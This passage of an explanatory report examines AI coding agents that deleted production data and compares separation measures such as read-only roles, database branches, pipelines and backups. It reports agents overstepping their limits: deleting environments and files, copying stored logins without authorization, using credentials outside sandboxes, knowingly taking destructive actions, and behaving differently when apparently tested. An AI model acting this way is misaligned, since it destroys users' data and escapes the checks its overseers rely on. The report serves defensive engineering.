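Even the number of losses is uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data favors incidents dramatic enough for somebody to report. A developer who wipes a small database and quickly restores it has little reason to post about it. A single tracker entry can also cover more than one deletion. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, covers reports from several developers.

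The companies that run the models can do better by searching their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, though for a different kind of harm than data loss. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The setup had given the models false information about their environment. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

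Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which turned up no others of similar severity. That lowered the rate to about one per 120 million, mostly because the wider search included so many other kinds of session.

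The same applies to deleted databases. A company that divided its losses by all its agents' sessions would get a reassuringly low rate, since most of those sessions may have had no access to production. The second factor in the formula includes only sessions with that access, and public reports don't give their number.

### Blaming the tool or the platform

Railway customers made the shadow-database mistake too, apparently without an agent, which supports Madden's argument that tools are more to blame than agents. A more careful model only partly addresses such mistakes, because the option remains dangerous for anyone not using that model.

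But better database tools would have affected at most four of the six cases in the table, because PocketOS lost its data through a request to its hosting company and DataTalks.Club lost its data through Terraform.

Crane objects to Railway defaults that apply to every customer. Platforms have an advantage in preventing data loss because they can change what a command does for thousands of projects whose owners will never read a guide to token scopes. Replit and Railway each added a protection within days of the deletions, which suggests that both could have done so earlier.

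A platform can protect only what it manages, though. Railway's grace period did nothing for the customers whose databases Prisma had emptied.

### Amazon's user error

Amazon has made the most direct case for blaming the user. In December 2025, its cloud business, AWS, had an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs.

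Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to a login, was broader than expected. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about it.

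Neither account mentions lost data, so the incident was an outage and doesn't belong in the table. Neither says that Kiro mistook production for a test system, and Amazon's statement doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

The accounts differ most visibly on whether there was another incident. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the other incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The day after the article appeared, Amazon published a statement calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if Amazon means that no customers noticed, but someone who read only the later one would conclude that there had been no other incident.

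Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the outage, but its comparison with other tools is weaker. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but only after deciding that deletion was a sensible repair. The outage required the role, but Kiro's choice still mattered, just as the six losses in the invented example can't be attributed only to the fact that 30% of sessions had access.

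Employees also said that Amazon normally required a second person to approve such changes, but that it treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need that second approval in either incident. By default, Kiro asks before acting, as Amazon also told The Stack, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the engineer had changed this setting or approved the deletion.

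Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The requirement fits Amazon's diagnosis because it changes the setup and not the model. Peer review would also catch some of Kiro's bad decisions if reviewers read them more carefully than most people read permission prompts.

Each side has reasons for its emphasis. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather customers blamed a role than the agent. Some of the employees were skeptical of the company's push for AI tools, which included a target for 80% of developers to code with them at least once a week. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates that would let anyone check. Cyera cites the same outage, which Amazon attributes to user error, as an example of agents damaging production systems.

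### The same setup with a different model

If the setup caused all of the data loss, changing the model would make no difference. OpenAI tested something close to this before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave GPT-5.5 and Sol the same opening parts of real coding sessions from inside the company and had each model continue them. Another model simulated the results of their commands, so no real systems were at risk. An automated monitor then rated the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4.

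Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. The setup can't explain the difference, because both models started from the same sessions with the same instructions. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in real internal use and says the absolute rates remain low.

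The simulation was good but imperfect. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Level 3 also includes actions that destroy nothing, such as switching off a monitoring system or uploading private code, so the increase for deletions alone may be larger or smaller.

OpenAI thinks that Sol is too eager to finish tasks and treats an action as allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. This is a fault in the model. A user who never wrote "don't touch the live database" has not given permission to delete it, and most people would understand that without being told.

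A user can still make such a fault much more damaging. In July 2026, the tech investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac after Sol ran the wrong command, one that permanently deletes files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he had given the model full access to his computer, which let the command reach everything on it.

Anthropic's models differ even more from one another. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If the rate of destructive commands in the invented example fell by the same proportion, the company would have one loss every two years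 instead of six a year.

That calculation is rough, because the tests measured whether a model left its sandbox, not whether it deleted anything. The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in a separate set of audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, and Opus 5.5 in 36%. Anthropic reported how often this happened but not how much it changed the models' behavior, so some of the improvement from 39% to 3.1% might not carry over to ordinary work.

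Some destructive behavior isn't caused by confusion. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions crossed a line. A clearer label on the production database would do little to prevent such actions, but a login without permission to delete would block deliberate and mistaken deletions equally well.

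In experiments, changing the setup while keeping the same models also made a large difference. In Kaya and colleagues' test, the models that often wiped production on Valkey never did so in the same task on the other database systems. These results and Anthropic's measure different things, so they can't establish whether the model or the setup matters more, but they show that both matter substantially.

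### How the factors affect each other

The formula might suggest that access belongs to the setup and destructive commands belong to the model. In practice, each side influences both numbers.

A model can increase its own access. OpenAI describes a session in which a user had asked Sol to keep work running on a remote computer, but the job couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored logins, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job, all without the user's authorization. The PocketOS agent found its token in a similar way. A model that stopped and reported the missing login would have had less access in practice, even with the same files on the same machine.

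The setup can also make an agent more likely to run a destructive command. OpenAI found that Sol could overreach more when its standing instructions emphasized persistence. An error message that recommends `--accept-data-loss` may have a similar effect. Neither the instructions nor the error message changes what the agent is able to delete.

People also adjust the setup to the model they have. When agents make fewer visible mistakes, users have less reason to read prompts or to keep live passwords away from the agents. Suppose the company in the example switches to a model that sends destructive commands a tenth as often. Because it sees fewer mistakes, the company runs ten times as many sessions and allows access to production in 60% of them instead of 30%. It can now expect 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 12 lasting losses a year, twice as many as before.

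## What separation enforces and what it costs

The invented company doubled its losses by giving a more careful model more access. Restricting access reduces losses with any model, but somebody has to maintain each restriction, and some restrictions also stop agents from doing useful work. The table starts with the measures that leave the least to the agent's judgment. Backups come last because they help only after data is lost.

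| Measure | What it blocks | What still gets through | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production credential in the session | Every command that needs a production login | Logins saved elsewhere on the computer, and bugs in code the agent writes | Everyone who handles a live password |
| Read-only database role | Changes and deletions through that login | Reading customers' data, and slow queries | Whoever adds tables |
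| Short-lived token for one environment | Requests to other environments, and any use after expiry | Anything destructive inside that environment | Whoever issues tokens |
| Branch or masked copy for each task | Damage to live data from commands sent to the copy | Commands sent to the live address, real emails and payments | Whoever sets masking rules and expiry dates |
| Pipeline or remote service applies changes | Changes that skip the review | Harmful changes that a reviewer approves | Whoever reviews changes and runs the pipeline |
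| Deletion protection | Deleting a whole database or server | Deleting rows and tables, or switching the protection off | Whoever runs the hosting account |
| Backups in a separate account | Permanent loss of older data | The deletion itself, and the loss of anything newer than the last copy | Whoever tests the backups |

### Logins and tokens

If the session contains no production credentials, the production server rejects the agent's commands, whether or not the agent has identified its environment correctly. Keeping those credentials out of the session is harder, because people fetch production passwords for debugging and forget to remove them, as someone did at Wisp.

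A company can make forgotten passwords useless by turning off password logins or restricting the network. *Manage roles*, from the data company Databricks, explains that an administrator of its Lakebase database service can turn off password logins for a whole project or for one database server. People and programs then log in with tokens. *Database migrations*, the instructions for a project on Amazon's cloud, describes a live database that accepts connections only from one program inside its private network.

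Neither option covers code the agent writes for later release. An agent that has never had access to the live orders can still add a bug that deletes them once the new version is running.

A read-only role lets an agent look at production without changing it. In PostgreSQL, the programmer could create one like this:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD 'oolong';
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
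```

PostgreSQL then rejects any attempt by this login to delete orders or drop the orders table. The second line covers only existing tables, so she has to repeat it for new ones or set a default that covers them. A PostgreSQL setting that starts every session in read-only mode is much weaker, because an agent can switch it off with one command. With either method, the agent can still read customers' addresses, and a badly written query can slow the shop down.

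A token limited to staging would have stopped the PocketOS agent. An expiry time would have helped only if the token had already expired when the agent found it, since the deletion took nine seconds and even a one-hour token lasts far longer than that.

Limits become harder to track when one agent gives work to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that each handover can only reduce what an agent may do:

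```
sub-agent's authority = user's permissions
                      ∩ main agent's permissions
                      ∩ sub-agent's permissions
```

The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it appears on every list. Expired permissions don't count. If the programmer can change both environments but lets the main agent change only staging, no sub-agent can change production, whatever the main agent asks it to do. Tallam tested the part of the system that makes these permission decisions but hasn't yet tested the whole design with working agents.

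### How database branching works

A database branch gives the agent a version of the data it can safely destroy. An ordinary copy duplicates every row, which can take hours for a large database, and it soon goes out of date. A branch starts with the same data but shares the parent's storage through copy-on-write, the method Railway uses for its backups.

PostgreSQL keeps its tables in small blocks called pages and normally overwrites a page when its contents change. Neon's *Use database branches as environments* explains that Neon separates the PostgreSQL program from the storage and saves each change as a new version, so several databases can refer to the same old version. Neon creates a branch in three steps:

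1. It records a pointer to the parent's state at a chosen moment.
2. It gives the branch its own computing power and its own connection string.
3. When somebody changes data on the branch, it stores only the changed pages.

Databricks' *Branches* illustrates the result with three pieces of data. If the tea shop's orders filled three pages and an agent deleted an order on page B, the two databases would look like this:

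| | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database | Original | Original | Original |
| Branch when created | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Branch after the deletion | Shared | Own version, without the order | Shared |

A reset on the branch works the same way. The branch stops referring to the old pages, but the live database still does, so it keeps every order.

Sharing also makes branches cheap. Neon's *Which managed Postgres services support giving each engineer a full copy* uses the example of ten engineers who each need a copy of a 50 GB database, with storage priced at $0.35 per gigabyte per month. Ten full copies and the original would take up 550 GB and cost $192.50 a month. If each engineer instead changes 1 GB on a branch, the total is 60 GB, or $21. Databricks offers this saving only on branches with an expiry date and charges for the full size of permanent ones.

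*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and undid their changes 50 times as often. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a customer table. The agent adds the column on one branch and fills it in on a second, where nearly every customer lands in the lowest tier. It then creates a third branch from the first and tries again with new thresholds. On a shared development database, the agent would have had to undo the failed attempt by hand.

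Current branching databases struggle when an agent tries thousands of alternatives. Ang and colleagues compared several and found that none supported all their test workloads at scale. Neon read and wrote data with almost no slowdown, but it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. A wait of a few seconds is unlikely to matter when an agent needs only one branch per task.

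A branch protects the live data only if the agent connects to the branch. By default, a new branch on Neon has the same passwords as its parent, according to Neon's *Protected branches*. An agent that replaces the branch's address with the live one can therefore log in to production. If the customer first marks the parent as protected, Neon generates new passwords for new branches.

Branching the database also doesn't isolate everything the agent touches. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) lists files, running programs, caches and outside services that lie beyond the database, and describes a prototype that branches the state of the whole operating system along with the database. Even this prototype can't unsend an email. If the tea shop's branch contains real customer records and the test program has the live key for the shop's mail service, a test of the order confirmation could email every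 customer in the branch.

### Real customers in test copies

A branch of the live database contains every customer's name and address. *Personal Data Breaches*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), advises developers to avoid real personal data in test environments where possible and use invented data instead. If tests do need real data, the company should document why and protect the copy as carefully as the original. The authority notes that a test system may be riskier than production, because its code is less reliable and more outside companies may have access to it.

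In April 2018, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a test database to fix a fault, according to Lexxion. It forgot the copy, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker reported that outsiders could access it through Digi's website. Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, explains that the EU's Court of Justice allowed the copying under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because customers could expect Digi to fix errors to keep its service working. Keeping the copy for almost a year and a half, however, was unlawful. The regulator finally fined Digi about €208,000, partly for poor security.

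Expiry dates would address Digi's failure, but agents may create branches without them. A masked branch created on Neon's website expires after a day by default. Branches created through the API, which an agent or script would probably use, have no default expiry date. An agent that makes a branch for each task could leave behind dozens of forgotten copies of the customer table.

Neon's *Data anonymization*, a beta feature, replaces sensitive values on a branch with masked ones and keeps the originals in the parent. Someone has to identify the sensitive columns, choose a masking function for each, and update the rules when the tables change. If the programmer adds the column for gift messages without a masking rule, the masked copy will contain messages such as "Happy birthday, Anna." Neon can also create a branch with the tables but no rows, which avoids this problem if invented orders are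 good enough for the test.

### Pipelines and remote migrations

Databricks can refresh a branch from its parent but not the other way round, so a change that works on a branch still has to reach the live database as a migration. With a deployment pipeline, the agent writes the migration file, a person reviews it, and an automated system that holds the live password runs it. Prisma's *Applying a migration* gives three steps for production:

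1. Check whether anybody has edited or deleted migration files by hand. This needs no database.
2. List the migrations that would run.
3. Run them on the production database.

Prisma generally advises against replacing the local address in `.env` with the production one, but describes how to do it for teams without a pipeline. If a programmer forgets to change it back, the next agent session will have the same kind of `.env` file that led to the loss of the 87 tables.

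The pipeline runs whatever the reviewer approves, including a migration that drops the wrong column. It loses its value if the agent can approve its own changes or edit the pipeline's script to print the password.

With a remote migration service, the database company runs the migrations. In July 2026, Prisma announced that one was coming soon for databases it hosts. According to Madden, the service can first test a migration on a copy of the production database, and it backs up the production database just before running the real migration. The agent needs only a token for the service and never gets the database password.

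The trial run would catch a migration that fails halfway. But a migration that drops the column of gift messages would run without errors on the duplicate, so someone still has to decide whether the column should be deleted. The token's limits also matter, because an agent allowed to request any migration can request a destructive one. The same applies to the private database on Amazon's cloud, where a script on the laptop sends SQL to the program inside the network. If that program runs any SQL it receives, an agent allowed to call it can do almost anything it could do with the password.

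### Deletion protection and backups

On Neon, nobody can delete a protected branch, the project that contains it or the server that runs it. Restoring the branch to an earlier state requires keeping a copy of the current one. These safeguards apply to the database as a whole, so an agent with an ordinary login can still drop every table inside it. An agent with access to Neon's API can also send a request that sets `"protected": false` and then delete the branch. The extra request helps against a careless deletion but less against an agent that tries to get around each error. Railway's grace period for deleted volumes helps even after the agent has made its mistake.

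Databricks and Neon also keep a history of changes. If someone drops a table at 10:23, the customer can create a branch of the database as it was at 10:22 and recover the table from it. In July 2025, Neon's *Branching* listed the default length of this history as one day, with longer periods on paid plans.

The history belongs to the same account as the database, so a company also needs copies in another account, where the agent's credentials can't delete them. The backup job should be able to add files to that account but not remove them, because otherwise an agent that finds the job's key can destroy the copies too. Someone also has to restore a copy regularly to check that it works. GitLab had several kinds of backup in 2017 and discovered during an outage that they didn't work.

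### Written rules, prompts and enforced limits

A line in CLAUDE.md takes a minute to write and can express things that permissions can't, such as "delete only the duplicates". In the test by Qu and colleagues, one sentence about what Claude Code was authorized to do stopped its overstepping. But the agents at Replit and PocketOS both broke written rules. Dodds (2026) argues in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* that a rule enforced by the model fails as soon as something persuades the model to ignore it. The PocketOS agent ignored its rules without an attacker's involvement.

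Confirmation prompts leave the decision to a person, who may approve almost everything, as Anthropic's tests showed. Users also turn off some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or Node.js, which in practice means almost any command.

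Anthropic's automatic check seems to work better than manual approval prompts. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm on the scale of deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This isn't a controlled comparison, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. The check also depends on judgment. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated an earlier statement by the user as permission.

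Enforced limits work even when no one is paying attention, but they are crude. A read-only role blocks necessary corrections as well as disastrous deletions. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since people have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. Teams that tire of this work may turn the sandbox off.

### Eight incidents with limited access

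The strongest evidence that separation has drawbacks comes from *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, a November 2026 study by Gustavo Pinto. Over ten days, Pinto directed Claude Code as it investigated eight database incidents in a system that sends marketing messages for a large technology company.

In development, the agent could change the code, run the program and test it against a local database. In production, it could search some logs and look at the server cluster, but couldn't restart anything or run commands in the database. When it needed live data, it wrote a query, and a person ran it through a read-only proxy and returned the result. The agent wrote 28 queries this way, 25 of them for one incident.

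The agent diagnosed three of the eight incidents with the access it had. The other five arose only when many processes ran at once, and its first diagnosis of each was wrong. Most of those five involved locks, which a database uses to stop two processes from changing the same data at the same time. In a deadlock, each process waits for a lock that another one holds.

| Incident | Access the agent lacked | Reasoning error |
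|---|---|---|
| A step waited for a lock held by its own process | Live view of locks | None |
| Unlocking failed without an error | Live view of locks | Its first guess contradicted the code |
| Messages went out too slowly | Live figures on throughput | It overlooked the setting responsible |
| One process deleted rows that another needed | A clear sign of which environment it was in | It fixed on an old, unrelated cause |
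| A retry after a deadlock erased unsaved work | The full deadlock report | It misread how undoing a transaction works |

Pinto found missing access in all five, alone in one and combined with weak reasoning in four. No incident came down to reasoning alone.

The missing access slowed the agent down. To see which process held a lock, it had to write a probe, which the team then released to production. Each deployment took about twelve minutes in the pipeline, and a wrong guess meant another deployment. In the deadlock incident, the database's log contained the full report, but the agent could read only the application's log, which truncated it. In the incident with the deleted rows, the agent started in the sandbox, a test environment, and had to switch to production.

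Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did, but the margin is narrow, with access missing in five incidents and reasoning failing in four. Pinto classified the incidents alone after taking part in the work, and couldn't replay them with more access. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model that the company preferred for its cost, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the errors.

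The agent mainly lacked information. A login that let it view the live locks but change nothing would have provided what was missing in two of the five incidents. Pinto recommends a read-only tool of this kind that logs every query, along with a recorder that saves locks and deadlocks before they disappear. A database branch would have been little help, because it copies the data but not the traffic that caused the faults.

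Limited access and review didn't prevent every mistake either. The agent had written the faulty retry as an urgent fix, even though the team required a second developer to approve each change.

### Gold's case for trusting agents

In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) prefers to accept the risk. Gold builds infrastructure for AI agents and gives them secrets including the keys to remote servers and an email password. Gold keeps the secrets in a vault, a program that passes them to a command when the command runs, so the model usually doesn't see the values, though it can look them up if it needs to.

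Gold's main argument for giving agents production access is speed. An agent with access can investigate an outage, read the logs, release a fix and check that it worked, all of which Gold would otherwise have to do. Companies also give access to inexperienced employees who might fall for a phishing email, because they need it for their jobs. Gold trusts only the newest models with this access, which Gold finds hard to trick, and considers permanent tight controls a bet against further progress.

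An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic partly supports Gold's view on trickery. Testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of Codex. Gold uses both products, including Sol for routine work.

Resistance to tricks doesn't prevent accidents, however. A vault makes it less likely that a secret will leak and let an outsider in, but in an accidental deletion, the agent uses a secret it is allowed to use on the wrong target. Gold concedes this, calling it "silly" to think that hiding a key removes the biggest risk, since an agent with an administrator's command line on a production server can still delete everything there. Gold runs agents in containers partly because agents sometimes delete the wrong directory, but the containers protect only Gold's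 own computer, not the servers that the agents log in to.

Kody, a product Dodds works on, keeps keys away from agents and adds them to requests only for approved addresses. With Kody, the agent in the PocketOS deletion would have found no token in a stray file. But PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses through Railway, so it would have had to approve Railway's API, which also accepts requests to delete volumes. Dodds acknowledges that the token's excessive permissions were a separate problem.

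Pinto's study supports Gold's point that agents work faster with production access. But three of Gold's four steps mostly involve reading, and a pipeline can handle the release. An agent with a good read-only view would keep much of the speed but could not wipe the database directly. Gold's arrangement makes more sense for someone working alone on systems that are quick to rebuild than for a company holding other people's orders.

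### A setup for two people

Suppose the tea shop is a two-person company, run by the programmer and the owner, who can't program. Its live database takes up 1 GB and runs on Neon. They could separate their environments like this:

1. The programmer marks the live database as protected and changes its password. The new password goes into the settings of the live site, the release pipeline and the backup job, and she keeps no copy on her laptop.
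2. She runs the agent in a container that includes the project folder but not her home folder, where her command-line tools save their logins.
3. For each task, a job in the pipeline creates a branch with empty tables, adds the thirty invented orders and gives her the connection string for `.env`. The job also deletes old branches every week. She keeps the key to Neon's API out of the agent's container, because the same API can remove the protection from the live database.
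4. If a fault appears only in production, she gives the agent a temporary login that can see locks and database activity but can't read the customer tables or change anything.
5. The agent proposes each migration as a file, which she reads and approves. The pipeline then runs it.
6. Every night, the backup job copies the live data to an account with another storage company. The owner keeps the login for that account, and the job can add files but not delete them. Once a month, the programmer restores the latest copy and counts the orders.

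Neon charges 35 cents a month to store the live database, and thirty orders add almost nothing. Computing time and backup storage cost extra, and protected branches require a paid plan. The larger burden is on the programmer's time, since she has to adjust the container whenever a task needs a new tool, read every migration and remember the monthly test.

If the agent now runs a reset, or enters the address from `.env` as a shadow database, the shop loses only thirty invented orders. The weak point is the review, because the programmer who asks for each change is also the only person who can judge it. If she approves a migration that drops the gift messages, the pipeline will delete them from the live database, and she will have to recover them from Neon's history or last night's copy.
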